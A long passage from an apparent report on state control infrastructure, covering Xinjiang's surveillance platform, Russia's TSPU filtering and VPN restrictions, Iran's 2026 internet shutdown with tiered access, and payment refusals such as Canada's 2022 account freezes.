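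There is less recent evidence about the platform itself. *Hardwired Repression* (2026), by the Washington research group Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), still describes it in the present tense, as one of the systems that centralise data from checkpoints, Wi-Fi sniffers and biometric collection. It is unclear how far the software has changed since the 2017 version.

More is known about who supplies the surveillance equipment. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a later C4ADS study, started from government and company purchasing records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, which numbered more than 300,000 according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). Police bureaus were the main buyers, and their purchases included AI systems that recognise people by their bodies. Much of the equipment came through China's three largest telecommunications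 companies, which also carry people's calls and internet traffic. C4ADS found that a Xinjiang subsidiary of one of them, China Telecom, runs at least four data centres in the region and also serves organisations designated as military or intelligence agencies.

### How far Xinjiang meets the six conditions

The system covers nearly everyone in Xinjiang. Local governments told officials to collect data from "everyone in every household", and the authorities took DNA samples, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65.

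The system identified people less reliably than this data collection suggests. The June 2017 bulletin reports problems with borrowed identity cards, unregistered phones and dead people's documents still in use. Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, used to get through checkpoints outside her own police precinct by pretending she had forgotten her card and acting like a wealthy student from the Han majority. In the summer of 2019 she scanned her card at a shopping mall instead and set off an alarm, according to ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* (2020).

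The platform was built to link each person's records to one identity number, and it largely did, but there were gaps. Officers investigating a phone, card or vehicle that had disappeared from the records could report that the person using it had left Xinjiang. From this, Human Rights Watch inferred that the platform might not be connected to police systems elsewhere in China, which would already have had that information.

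The authorities could single people out for penalties ranging from a ban on leaving the country to house arrest and the camps. They mostly restricted people's movements and did not need to refuse them a payment, a connection or an app. They did not need the phone maker's cooperation either. When traffic police stopped Nurmuhemmet, other officers plugged his iPhone into a machine and returned it five minutes later.

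People had few ways to avoid the system, because trying to avoid it could itself look suspicious. Someone who gave up a smartphone fitted one of the 36 types, and a phone that went "off-grid" triggered an alert. Common direction was the easiest condition to meet, because the Party commanded the police and could give orders to the state-owned suppliers. The Party also monitored its own officials. The app scored their performance, and those who seemed disloyal risked detention.

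The system required a great deal of labour. From 2014, the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor residents, and from 2016 some had to stay regularly in Muslim families' homes. One official lamented that colleagues' eyes were "so tired and reddened" from keeping up with the platform's requirements. The New Lines Institute's *The Global Implications of Re-education Technologies in Northwest China* reports that officers also decided whom to detain, and used interrogations as well as the platform's data to judge who was "unsafe". Officers used the records to decide where to go, but most of the control came from the officers themselves, the checkpoints and the camps.

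Automation may reduce that labour. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

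## Russia's filtering equipment in internet providers' networks

Control in Xinjiang relied mostly on officers and checkpoints. Russia's government has tried to control what people can reach online by requiring filtering equipment in internet providers' networks. The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, runs this equipment remotely. Russians call it TSPU, from the initials of their phrase for "technical means of countering threats". It acts on each connection as it happens, so the filtering doesn't require forecasting what anyone will do.

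### How a provider recognises and stops traffic

When Marta opens a news site, her provider has several chances to recognise the site and stop her.

| What the provider examines | How it can stop the traffic | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The destination address on every packet | Discard packets going to that address | Cuts off every other site that shares the address |
| The request for the site's address, if it goes to the provider's resolver | Give a false answer or none | Has no effect on people who use another resolver |
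| The site's name in the opening message of an encrypted connection | Discard the packets that follow, or fake a signal that ends the connection | Fails if the opening message does not show the name |
| The format, size and timing of the traffic | Block or slow everything with that pattern | Catches harmless traffic that looks similar |

Ordinary network equipment reads only a packet's address, which is all it needs to deliver the packet. To read the name in an opening message or recognise a pattern, a provider needs deep packet inspection, which examines the contents or patterns of traffic as it passes.

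Encryption hides what Marta reads and types, but usually not the site's name, because her phone has to send the name first so that a server hosting many sites can set up encryption for the right one.

A VPN hides more by sending all of Marta's traffic in encrypted form to a server elsewhere, which passes it on, so the provider sees only a connection to that server. To keep her from the news site, the provider has to recognise and block the VPN. Many VPNs send traffic in a distinctive format, but newer ones imitate ordinary encrypted web traffic, and a censor who blocks all such traffic also blocks online shops and banks.

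Providers can also slow a service down, and users may then blame the service. *TSPU* (Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues, 2022) describes two occasions when Russia slowed Twitter. In 2021 the limit was about 130 kilobits per second, at which a two-megabyte photo takes two minutes to load. In late February 2022 it was 600 to 700 bytes per second, at which the same photo would have taken about 50 minutes.

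### From thousands of providers to one regulator

Russia has had a national register of banned sites since 2012. At first each provider blocked the listed sites in its own way, and some did it badly. In 2015 Roskomnadzor introduced sensors that checked whether providers were blocking the sites and triggered an automatic fine if they were not, according to *Access Denied* (2026), a report by the Anti-Corruption Foundation (ACF), a Russian opposition group.

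Russia next restricted VPNs. A law in force since November 2017 let them operate only if they blocked the listed sites for Russian users, and Russian operators had to block any VPN that refused. *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026), by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, recounts that an order of March 2018 also barred providers from using the page shown in place of a banned site to explain how to get round the block.

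The old system failed publicly in 2018, when Roskomnadzor tried to block the messaging app Telegram. Telegram kept moving to new IP addresses at large cloud companies, so the regulator blocked millions of addresses belonging to firms such as Amazon. ACF reports that the blocks disrupted Microsoft's app store and Sony's PlayStation Network. *Behind the curtain* (2026), by Mediazona, another independent outlet, reports that they also disabled some internet-connected water boilers. Telegram kept working, and Roskomnadzor gave up.

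The "sovereign internet" law, in force since November 2019, moved filtering from the providers to state equipment in their networks, known as TSPU. Providers must supply space, power and remote access for the equipment. They cannot switch it off, and they are liable for any traffic that bypasses it. A small provider may instead send its traffic through a larger one that has the equipment. Roskomnadzor said that by August 2023 TSPU covered all the connection points of the major providers.

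In 2026, Mediazona found that courts in Moscow and St Petersburg had begun fining providers whose traffic bypassed the TSPU filtering equipment. Roskomnadzor's staff opened a banned site, typically YouTube, through the provider's network. If the site loaded and the equipment had no record of the visit, they reported the provider. The courts ruled against the provider in every recorded verdict.

Before 2019 the regulator depended on the skill and willingness of thousands of internet providers to block sites. It can now change what the whole country can reach by changing its own settings. It first visibly used this power in 2021, when it slowed Twitter. The slowdown looked much the same at providers across Russia, even though Twitter's domains were not on the public register of blocked sites.

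### Measuring the equipment

Xue and colleagues tested TSPU from home connections with three providers, in Moscow, St Petersburg and Krasnoyarsk. They connected to their own machines in the United States and put the name of a banned site in the opening message. If the connection failed with that name but worked with a harmless one, something on the route was filtering by name. They attributed a blocking method to TSPU only if it was the same at all three providers, because providers' own filters differ.

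The researchers then drew 10,000 domain names at random from those added to the register since the start of 2022. TSPU blocked the same 9,655 of them at all three providers. The providers' own systems blocked far fewer, and two of them blocked only 1,302 and 3,943. TSPU also blocked sites that were not on the register, including Google's news and app store sites, so the register no longer showed everything the state was blocking.

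The equipment rarely failed to block requests. The researchers sent 20,000 requests for each method of blocking, and at most 2.2% got through. At the two providers where traffic passed through more than one TSPU device, at most 0.3% did.

Researchers needed a test that worked from abroad to estimate how widely Russia had installed TSPU. Computers can split a packet into fragments, and TSPU accepted packets in up to 45 fragments but discarded those in 46. Linux computers accept 64 by default, and only 0.7% of a sample of a million American connection points had a limit like TSPU's. The researchers checked the test on several thousand Russian routers and switches by also contacting them from an address that TSPU blocked, and the two tests agreed more than 97% of the time.

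In April 2022, researchers sent harmless fragmented packets to 4,005,138 connection points in Russia. About a quarter, 1,013,600, were behind equipment that behaved like TSPU, in 650 of the 4,986 networks tested. The true share was probably higher, because the test could not detect devices in the position that Roskomnadzor recommends, or devices that process only outgoing traffic. Big networks were much more likely to have the equipment, and home connections were more likely than data centres to be behind it.

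In about 70% of cases, the filtering device was within two steps of the user. China instead filters mainly at its borders and at large exchanges. Russia could not easily copy that design because its internet developed as thousands of private networks with many links between them.

By 2026 Russian networks could block Telegram as well. Xynou (2026), in *Russia blocked Telegram*, analysed tests that volunteers ran on 547 Russian networks with an app from OONI, a project that measures internet censorship. Test failures began to rise around 15 March and jumped on 20 March. Some networks had few tests, and the block did not appear on every network.

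Limited capacity may be one reason for the gaps. A telecoms source told the newspaper Kommersant that the equipment cannot always handle the volume of traffic, so blocked sites occasionally become reachable. The digital ministry plans to increase the equipment's capacity two and a half times by 2030.

### Mobile shutdowns, allowlists and Max

Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. YouTube slowed down in 2024. In August 2025 Roskomnadzor blocked voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, officially to prevent fraud, and it later restricted the apps themselves.

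In spring 2025 the authorities also began switching off mobile internet in whole areas, a cruder method that needs no inspection of traffic. They cite the threat of Ukrainian drones, but shutdowns have also reached Omsk and Tyumen, far from the front. Central Moscow lost mobile internet for nearly three weeks in March 2026. Mediazona, citing the Russian business outlet The Bell, reports that the FSB security service gave operators lists of the base stations to disable. A month earlier, parliament had approved a bill that lets the FSB demand shutdowns. Between readings, legislators removed the condition that there be a security threat.

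To make the shutdowns bearable, the government introduced an allowlist in September 2025, a list of the only sites that stay reachable during them. It began with 57 sites, including state media, banks, the government services portal Gosuslugi and the main online shops. A VPN can get past an ordinary filter by disguising its traffic so that the filter doesn't recognise it, but this doesn't work against an allowlist, which blocks any server whose address is not listed.

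Allowlists have since become routine on mobile networks. In Russia's Central Federal District, which includes Moscow, only 30.5% of mobile sessions in July 2026 were unrestricted, according to data from the network-monitoring company Vigo in Meduza's *Kommersant* (2026). In three regions on the Ukrainian border, the share was 12%. These are shares of sessions, not people, and someone limited to the allowlist when outdoors may have much wider access through a home connection. Russians described their lives to Mediazona as "running from Wi-Fi to Wi-Fi".

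Extending the allowlist to every connection would be difficult. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that Russian companies rely on foreign hosting, security certificates and software updates, and that the list would need correcting whenever one of these services changed its address. *Kremlin Tests Out Its 'Nuclear Option' for the Internet in Russia* (Zair-Bek, 2026) describes nationwide allowlists as a fallback for an existential threat to the regime. They are the most restrictive option the government has short of a near-total disconnection like Iran's in 2026.

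The state also wants people to use its own messenger, Max, built by the technology company VK. A law passed in December 2025 requires managers of apartment buildings outside Moscow to contact residents through Max, and some schools and universities have threatened students who refused to install it. In March 2026, a technical analysis found that the Android version checked whether a VPN was running and sent the result to its own servers. The company denied wrongdoing and said it needed users' addresses for voice calls, an explanation that Mediazona calls misleading.

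More than 107 million people have registered for Max, according to the official count, but many use it as little as they can. Some officials bought a second phone just for Max, and units fighting in Ukraine received orders not to use it because it was not secure enough.

### What is law and what is only planned

The draft budget for the next three years includes nearly 60 billion rubles for traffic filtering, which Meduza calls a record. Roskomnadzor has already spent 2.27 billion rubles on machine-learning filters, according to The Moscow Times' *Роскомнадзор потратил 2 миллиарда рублей на ИИ для блокировок VPN* (2026), and planned to spend almost 10.2 billion on installing and upgrading TSPU in 2026.

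News reports often mix rules that apply now with ideas that ministries are still discussing.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| VPNs must block banned sites for Russian users | Law since 2017 |
| No advertising of VPNs; using one can increase the penalty for some crimes | Law since 2025 |
| Russian hosting companies may not serve VPNs that bypass blocks | Law since summer 2026 |
| Large Russian sites must refuse visitors who use a VPN | Ministry instruction, April 2026 |
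| A one-year hosting ban for people caught running such VPNs on Russian servers | Draft |
| FSB oversight of companies' internal networks | Draft |
| A cap on each user's foreign traffic | Under discussion |
| Fines for using a VPN | Under discussion in mid-2026 |
| A state register of all mobile devices | Postponed indefinitely |

Using a VPN remains legal. The instruction to large sites is not a law, but companies that ignored it risked losing their official accreditation as technology firms and their place on the allowlist.

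Most VPN servers are abroad, so a VPN user's traffic counts as foreign even when it goes to a Russian shop. A VPN could avoid the proposed cap by renting servers in Russia, but the hosting ban now prevents this.

The ministry has changed the proposal several times. In March 2026 it asked mobile operators to charge extra for more than 15 gigabytes of foreign traffic a month, then postponed the plan until after the September elections. CNews' *Удар по VPN* (2026) reported in October that the threshold would be 50 gigabytes. Later that month, Forbes reported a plan to send all foreign traffic through TSPU and cap it there, apparently on home connections too. The ministry replied that it was too early to say what the final bill would include.

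A cap could also affect people who have never used a VPN. A Russian web page may load its fonts or pictures from abroad, and traffic between two Russian networks sometimes passes through another country, according to Meduza's *Russia still hasn't found an effective way to curb VPNs* (2026).

### How well it works

VPN use has grown with the restrictions. The share of Russians who say they use one rose from 23% in 2022 to 36% in 2026, according to Brandsit's *Internet censorship in Russia is driving an increase in VPN use*, which cites Reuters. In a poll by ACF, 13% said they used VPNs regularly and 27% occasionally. CEPA, a Washington policy institute, cites a model based on search queries that estimates up to 66 million users. Roskomnadzor, the regulator, has no count of its own. In The Moscow Times' *As Kremlin Cuts Off the Internet, VPNs Become a Way of Life* (2026), Alexei Kozlyuk of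 the VPN Guild association says that if Roskomnadzor could track every VPN connection, it could block them effectively.

These figures come from surveys and estimates, and people may hide their VPN use because the state dislikes it. But they all suggest that at least a third of Russians can get past the filters some of the time. The filters still affect everyone else. In ACF's poll, 42% of people knew what a VPN was but had never used one.

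The blocks have also hurt the government's own media. In early April 2026, only 5% of users could reach Telegram without a VPN, according to *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026), an analysis by OSW, a Polish state research institute. Pro-government Telegram channels lost about 40% of their views in the second half of March, while opposition channels lost only 17%, because more of their readers already used VPNs.

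Roskomnadzor aims to block VPNs with 92% effectiveness by 2030. Kolomychenko (2026), in *Kremlin Struggles to Solve a VPN Problem of Its Own Making*, doubted in July that it would succeed, because the filters were near capacity and could not reliably recognise VPNs that imitate ordinary web traffic. Kolomychenko expected a war of attrition, and later events were consistent with this. Ten VPN services reported tighter restrictions in a single week after the September elections, and in December VPN administrators said that Roskomnadzor was blocking their addresses faster, according to Antipov (2026), in *Одна минута на 19 IP-адресов. Администраторы VPN рассказали, как ускорились блокировки*.

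Officials hope neural networks can raise the effectiveness of VPN blocking to 95%, according to CNews' *Нейросети нацелят против россиян. Их обучат выявлять и блокировать VPN* (2026). That figure doesn't count the ordinary traffic that the filter blocks by mistake. If, for example, 100,000 of every million connections were disguised VPNs, a filter that caught 95% of them and wrongly blocked 1% of the others would stop 95,000 VPN connections and 9,000 ordinary ones.

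Precision = 95,000 ÷ (95,000 + 9,000) = 91%

This filter is far more precise than the hypothetical detector of attackers in Xinjiang, mainly because VPNs are much more common than attackers. It would still block 9,000 ordinary connections in every million, including some belonging to banks, hospitals and factories. Experts quoted by The Moscow Times expect the machine-learning filters to block companies' own VPNs and cloud services by mistake.

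Some blocking methods already cause damage on that scale. Xynou mentions reports of a newer one that cuts off downloads from content delivery networks after 16 to 20 kilobytes. These networks store copies of many companies' sites, and a typical web page is much larger than 20 kilobytes, so many ordinary services stopped working.

Allowlists have the opposite problem of letting in things that officials want to keep out. A site approved as an online shop can later change its contents, and unapproved sites can share addresses with approved ones. In August 2026 the ministry asked hosting companies to move approved sites to separate blocks of addresses, according to Meduza's *Russia's Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026).

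The restrictions have hurt businesses. During the Moscow shutdown, couriers could not work and card terminals in cafés stopped. In the border region of Bryansk, a teenager told Mediazona that most shops no longer took cards. In a survey by the Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs, 85% of companies called the effects critical or significant. In the state pollster's surveys, support for Putin's policies fell from 75.1% in January to 67.8% in early April, although the economy was also getting worse. The government postponed some measures until after the elections but did not reverse the main ones.

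### Categories of traffic or named people

Russia comes close to meeting the condition of coverage. The equipment is in the major providers' networks, small providers can send their traffic through it, and courts fine providers that let traffic bypass it. Russia meets the condition of common direction more fully. Roskomnadzor runs the filters, the FSB can order mobile shutdowns, and the ministry can threaten to remove a website from the allowlist. Apple, a foreign company, also removes VPN apps from its Russian store at Roskomnadzor's request. Planned licensing rules could push out small providers, which have about 30% of the fixed broadband market, and leave five companies that OSW expects the state to control fully.

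The authorities can also identify people and link records to a considerable extent. Providers know who pays for each line. Under SORM, a separate interception system, operators must store records and content for years and give them to the FSB on demand. In early 2026 the FSB demanded that several large banks install it too, and left those that refused off the allowlist.

Control of named individuals is much less developed. TSPU's known rules apply to a site, a type of VPN or a kind of connection, whoever the user is. Shutdowns apply to everyone near a base station, and another rule cuts off mobile internet for 24 hours on any foreign SIM card when it first connects in Russia.

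Websites that refuse VPN users come closer to controlling individuals. Gosuslugi and the state-controlled bank Sberbank know their customers by name, so each refusal affects an identified person. But the sites refuse people for using a VPN, and the refusal ends when the person switches it off. The proposed traffic cap would go further because the equipment would have to count each user's traffic separately, though the limit would presumably be the same for everyone.

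Targeting one person through TSPU may already be technically possible. Roskomnadzor advises providers to install the equipment before the point where they merge many subscribers behind one shared address, so it can probably tell one household's line from another's. Xue and colleagues warn that this position makes it well suited to targeted surveillance. To target one person, the authorities would also have to find that person's other connections, such as a second SIM card or a neighbour's Wi-Fi.

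Many people already have such alternatives. Some Russians carry one phone for Max and state services and another, with a VPN, for everything else. CEPA sees the planned device register as an attempt to stop this. If the register linked every phone to its owner, the authorities could order operators to refuse service to all of one person's phones.

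## Iran's 88-day internet shutdown in 2026

Russia's filters block particular sites and tools while most other traffic gets through. In 2026, Iran's government instead cut nearly the whole population off from the foreign internet, then sold or granted access to people it had approved.

The first shutdown began on 8 January, during nationwide protests over the economy, and lasted until late that month. The second began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Cloudflare (2026), which carries traffic for many of the world's websites, recorded that traffic in Iran fell that morning to well under 1% of previous levels. NetBlocks, a group that tracks shutdowns, counted 2,093 hours of near-total isolation before a partial reopening on 26 May, day 88. It called this the longest nationwide shutdown in modern history, according to the Miami Herald's *Iran's Internet restored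 for some after 88 days of blackout*.

### One gateway for the whole country

Iranian internet providers connect to the rest of the world mainly through a gateway run by the state-controlled Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. One order to this company can stop almost all foreign traffic, whatever the individual providers want.

A government can carry out such an order in two ways. Networks announce to each other which addresses they can deliver to, and the government can withdraw those announcements, which leaves outsiders without a route into the country. Iran did this in part in 2019, when the share of its address blocks visible to the world fell from 85% to 55%. The government can also leave the announcements in place and have equipment on the route discard the packets, as happened in 2026. Monitoring only the announcements would not have revealed the 2026 shutdown.

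*A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) therefore compared the announcements with two other measurements. The first was a daily count of Iranian machines that answered Censys, a service that scans the whole internet. The count fell from about 935,000 to between 10,000 and 11,000. For the second, the researchers tried to contact one address in each of 4,417 Iranian blocks from Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York. About 97% did not answer.

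A single address that doesn't answer proves little, because it may be unused or behind a firewall. Most of the test addresses did not answer even after the reopening. The timing is better evidence, and it points to one central switch. On 26 May, about 430 blocks changed state within the same 18 hours, as seen from all five cities, while the announcements barely changed. The researchers count 86 days from 1 March, because the number of machines that answered collapsed that day, but they also found signs of partial blocking on 28 February.

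After each reopening, the count of machines was instead too high, rising to 3.6 times its normal level. When the researchers contacted every address in 20 of the affected blocks, about 93% returned the same 46-byte reply, including addresses that cannot belong to any device. Equipment at the gateway was sending these replies, so most of the extra machines did not exist.

The National Information Network kept running during the shutdown. Iran has spent years building this domestic network so that government and other critical services can work without foreign connections. Index on Censorship's *Offline by decree* (2026) reports that most people could open only local sites. Measurements from abroad can't show how well those sites worked.

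### From a general shutdown to selective permission

Some people never lost access. Officials and others close to the state had "white" SIM cards, which are exempt from filtering. Mobile operators also sold a service called Internet Pro. *The New Map of Tiered Internet Access in Iran* (Saremifar, 2026) describes Internet Pro's categories, based on a table of the services open to each.

| Who | Credential or fee | What it opened |
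|---|---|---|
| Officials and people close to the state | White SIM card | Nearly everything |
| Journalists | Approval by an official list | Most large platforms, in some cases without WhatsApp |
| Academics | Registration, professors first | YouTube and research material |
| Traders and companies | Commercial card or business licence, signed undertaking | Messaging for some, private company networks for others |
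| Some ordinary customers | Identity check, signed undertaking, about ten times the normal price | The filtered internet of before the war |
| Everyone else | None | Domestic sites |

The evidence for sales to ordinary customers is thinner than for the rest. It consists largely of pictures of an undertaking form, an activation message and a sales booth.

Business users applied for Internet Pro through a mobile operator, which matched the applicant's national identity number to the owner of the SIM card. *From the Open Internet to Internet Sovereignty* (2026), by Filterwatch, which monitors internet policy in Iran, explains that users usually received a fixed internet address, so the authorities could trace everything done through it. Filterwatch confirmed with three customers that in early April the service opened WhatsApp but not Telegram. Freelancers could not apply, according to Tehran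 Bureau. Marta's employer might have qualified as a medical business, but companies could register only a limited number of staff, and Marta, as a receptionist, would probably not have been one of them.

A government that wants to stop dissidents from publishing normally has to find them among millions of harmless users. If it blocks everyone first, it only has to identify the people it lets through. It doesn't need to predict who will protest, and its mistakes affect people who are already cut off. Approved users also risk losing their access.

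The government blamed the war, and its spokeswoman said access would return to normal "once the shadow of war is gone", according to Gulf News' *Selective web access leaves most Iranians offline as elites log back on*. But the Supreme Council of Cyberspace had approved a bylaw on tiered access in July 2025, according to Shahrzad's *Iran Passes Bylaw Expanding Censorship with Tiered Internet Policy* (2025), and the first operator began selling Internet Pro on 25 February, three days before the attack. Saremifar also argues that an open connection was treated as safe for paying customers but too dangerous for the public because the customers were identified by name. That is mostly persuasive, although a small number of known connections is also easier to defend against foreign hackers.

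Linking SIM cards to names also lets the authorities punish individuals. In 2025 they cut off the SIM cards of people who had criticised the state. Ali Akbar Gorji, a law professor, said they would restore his service only if he deleted his posts and published material supporting the Islamic Republic, according to Radio Farda's *Speak Out, Lose Service*. Those affected received text messages saying that "artificial intelligence" had identified their activities. If so, it was recognising posts they had already written, which required no prediction.

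### What it cost

Estimates of the economic damage vary widely. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) puts the direct cost at $30 million to $40 million a day and indirect costs at about twice that, and reports that 10 million jobs depend on connectivity. Over 88 days, the direct cost alone would total $2.6 billion to $3.5 billion. Babel's *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions* (2026) reports losses of more than $6 million a day, or about $0.5 billion in total. The lower figure probably counts fewer kinds of loss.

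In a national survey that the president's office published in May, 47.5% of respondents reported harm to a business or lower income, and 36.1% reported disruption to education. Only 8.2% wanted to keep the restrictions as they were, according to Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026). The shutdown also hurt the state's own mobile operators, which earn money from data traffic. Saremifar suggests that lost revenue was one reason they wanted to sell Internet Pro.

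Ordinary VPNs were of little use, because the gateway discarded their packets too. From about the second week, sellers offered "configurations", connection profiles that used a route that was still open. For *The price of access*, Payande (2026) interviewed ten business owners, technicians and users in Iran and found that a gigabyte bought this way cost 4 million to 7 million rials, 40 to 70 times the price of bypassing the filters before the war. Payande suspects that the profiles depended on a small number of controlled gateways, which would mean that somebody with privileged access was reselling it. People also resold Internet Pro SIM cards.

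Many Iranians on social media accuse the Revolutionary Guards of profiting from the VPN trade, but the evidence is poor. Digital Impact Lab (2026), in *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*, found estimates of the VPN market ranging from 12 trillion to 105 trillion tomans (a toman is ten rials). It also pointed out that buying a VPN with a bank card identifies the buyer. One user recalled going without internet for four or five days at a time to afford the next VPN configuration.

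### After the reopening

Two days after access began to return, NetBlocks put connectivity at 86% of its earlier level, while the network analysis company Kentik put traffic at about 40%. Both could be right, because NetBlocks measured whether devices could connect and Kentik measured how much data moved. Filterwatch argues that the authorities reopened the gateway just enough to look normal to foreign monitors while keeping capacity low. The head of the gateway company said traffic needed several days to recover after such a long interruption. Two months later, people still commonly complained of slow and unstable connections, which fits Filterwatch's account better but does not prove that the authorities intended to deceive monitors.

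In a June survey, 74.4% of internet users still relied on VPNs or similar tools, down from 78.6% a year earlier, according to Filterwatch's *A Fraying Connection* (2026). Only 24% used domestic social platforms exclusively. So the shutdown did not move most people onto the state's preferred services, though it made the alternatives more expensive and riskier. A July directive from the intelligence ministry threatens five to ten years in prison for sending videos or information to media it lists as hostile.

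The authorities are also using prices. On 23 October they approved increases of up to 40%, the third rise in less than a year. Filterwatch's *From Quiet Price Hikes to Official Approval* (2026) explains that foreign traffic costs the full rate while domestic platforms receive subsidies. Filterwatch also reports that the authorities have cut the phone lines of businesses that sell through Instagram.

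A new bill would tighten the rules further. Lawmakers received the draft by early September, and critics said it resembled an earlier bill that parliament had abandoned after an outcry, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill*. *Iran Regime Revives Internet Control Plan as Power Struggle Deepens* (Aslani, 2026) reports that the revived plan includes more identity checks. A special committee of parliament was still reviewing it by late October, according to the Tehran newspaper Etemad, cited in *Iranian Regime's Parliament Moves to Tighten Internet Controls* (Galestan, 2026). Aslani and Galestan both write for sites that oppose the government.

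### Satellite internet and its owner

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, bypasses the gateway. A dish on a roof connects to satellites, which pass the traffic to the internet outside Iran.

*This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reports estimates that about half a million people in Iran, mostly in northern Tehran, have access to satellite internet. That is less than 1% of the population. If five people share each dish, there would be about 100,000 dishes, but owners hide them and nobody has a reliable count.

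The state has made Starlink terminals expensive and dangerous to own. A terminal that costs about $550 in neighbouring countries sold for up to $2,000 in Iran during the war, Payande found. Under a bill that parliament approved in October 2025, people who use, carry, buy or sell one can face up to two years in prison, according to Kurdistan24's *Iran Approves Harsher Espionage Penalties Following 12-Day Conflict with Israel*. Habibinia describes raids on homes and traps for buyers. Filterwatch's *Starlink’s Resilience Despite Interference* (2026) reported that jamming in Tehran in January caused 10% to 40% of data packets to be lost in some neighbourhoods, but the service still worked.

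On 30 September 2026 the deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink became widespread, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the country's electricity instead. Digital Impact Lab thinks he was mainly trying to discourage people from buying Starlink, since no other official in the material it reviewed repeated the claim. A power cut would also stop banks, hospitals and water pumps, while dishes with batteries or generators might keep working. Even if he was bluffing, Hakami acknowledged that the shutdown depends on the state controlling the country's connections to the outside internet.

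Starlink users depend on a different owner, SpaceX, which made the service free in the region after pleas from activists and President Trump, according to CircleID's *Why Starlink is Failing to Pierce Iran’s Total Internet Blackout*. A dish is useless without SpaceX's satellites and an account the company accepts, so SpaceX could refuse service to one subscriber or the whole country. The Space Review refers to this control in the title of its article *When Iran took the Internet hostage, Elon Musk held the keys* (2026). Iran's government cannot order SpaceX to refuse service, but the American government has much more influence over the company. For now, SpaceX's interests and those of Iranian users largely coincide, but if millions of people came to rely on Starlink, it would become a chokepoint too.

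### The six conditions in Iran

A general shutdown needs fewer of the conditions than a tiered system does.

| Condition | Cutting off everyone | Admitting approved people |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Met for foreign traffic, apart from satellite links and a few foreign-hosted services | The same |
| Identification | Not needed | Largely met, but people resell SIM cards |
| Joined records | Not needed | Partly met, through identity number, SIM card and business licence |
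| Selective refusal | Not met | Met for people and for individual services |
| No usable alternative | Met for most people at first, less so once configurations were on sale | The same |
| Common direction | Met at the gateway | Disputed between institutions |

Iran came closer than Russia to controlling named individuals, but it controlled only their foreign connections. People without approval could still use domestic sites, meet others and travel. Iran also had to accept enormous damage to its economy, because it could not leave harmless users connected without checking them one by one.

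The last condition was weaker in practice than the single gateway suggests. The Supreme National Security Council approved Internet Pro in February, but President Masoud Pezeshkian's government said it opposed tiered access, according to ABC17 News. In May Pezeshkian set up a special committee that voted 9 to 2 to restore access. The next day, as traffic began to return, an administrative court suspended the committee's decisions after a member of the Supreme Council of Cyberspace and others signed a complaint, but the reopening went ahead.

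## Payment refusal in Canada, at the International Criminal Court and in online game shops

Iran's government could cut off foreign internet traffic with one order because nearly all of it crossed one gateway. A card payment instead passes through several companies, any of which can refuse it, so a government or campaign group that wants to stop certain payments can choose which company to pressure.

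### The companies in a card payment

When Marta buys a train ticket on the railway's website, the request for payment goes through four steps.

1. The website passes her card details to a processor, a company such as Stripe that handles payments for shops.
2. The processor sends the request to the railway's bank, which the industry calls the acquirer.
3. The acquirer passes it to the card network, usually Visa or Mastercard, which works out from the card number which bank issued the card.
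4. That bank, the issuer, checks Marta's balance, looks for signs of fraud, and approves or declines the payment. The answer returns along the same route within seconds.

The money moves later, when the issuer pays the acquirer through the network's settlement system. Some companies fill more than one role. American Express, for example, often both issues the card and runs the network.

| Company | Whom it deals with | What it can refuse |
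|---|---|---|
| Marta's bank (issuer) | Marta | One payment, one card or her whole account |
| Card network | Banks | A type of sale, a country or a bank's membership |
| The railway's bank (acquirer) | The railway, often through a processor | The railway as a customer |
| Processor | The railway | The railway's account, or some of the things it sells |

The network has no contract with Marta or the railway. It sets rules for the banks, which write them into their contracts with processors and shops. If a shop breaks a rule, the network can fine the acquirer, so an acquirer has a reason to drop a doubtful shop before anyone asks. The shop may then struggle to find another bank, because Mastercard keeps a list of merchants that acquirers have dropped, and acquirers check it before taking on a new one. An entry normally stays for five years.

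The best-known early refusal came in December 2010, when PayPal, Mastercard, Visa and Bank of America stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, a publisher of leaked documents that had begun releasing American diplomatic cables. No court had ordered this, and the US Treasury said a month later that it lacked the evidence to put WikiLeaks on its sanctions list. WikiLeaks said the blockade had cost it 95% of its income. It began accepting bitcoin in 2011, and in 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Visa's local partner to process the donations again.

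### Canada's frozen accounts

In late January 2022, hundreds of trucks and other vehicles parked in the centre of Ottawa to protest against Covid-19 rules, including a vaccine requirement for truckers crossing the border. Other protesters blocked border crossings. On 4 February, the private fundraising company GoFundMe closed a campaign that had raised more than C$10 million for the protest and returned the money to donors. On 14 February, the federal government declared an emergency under the Emergencies Act, which no government had used before.

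The Government of Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022), issued the next day, required financial companies to stop dealing with any "designated person", meaning anyone who took part, directly or indirectly, in an assembly that the emergency regulations prohibited. The order applied to banks, credit unions, insurers, crowdfunding sites and companies that hold, authorise, transmit or settle payments, so it covered almost every step of a purchase like Marta's. It also covered cryptocurrency. Companies had to check "on a continuing basis" whether any customers met the definition, and report those who did to the police or the intelligence service. Nobody could sue a company for complying. No judge had to approve a freeze, and the order gave people no way to contest one.

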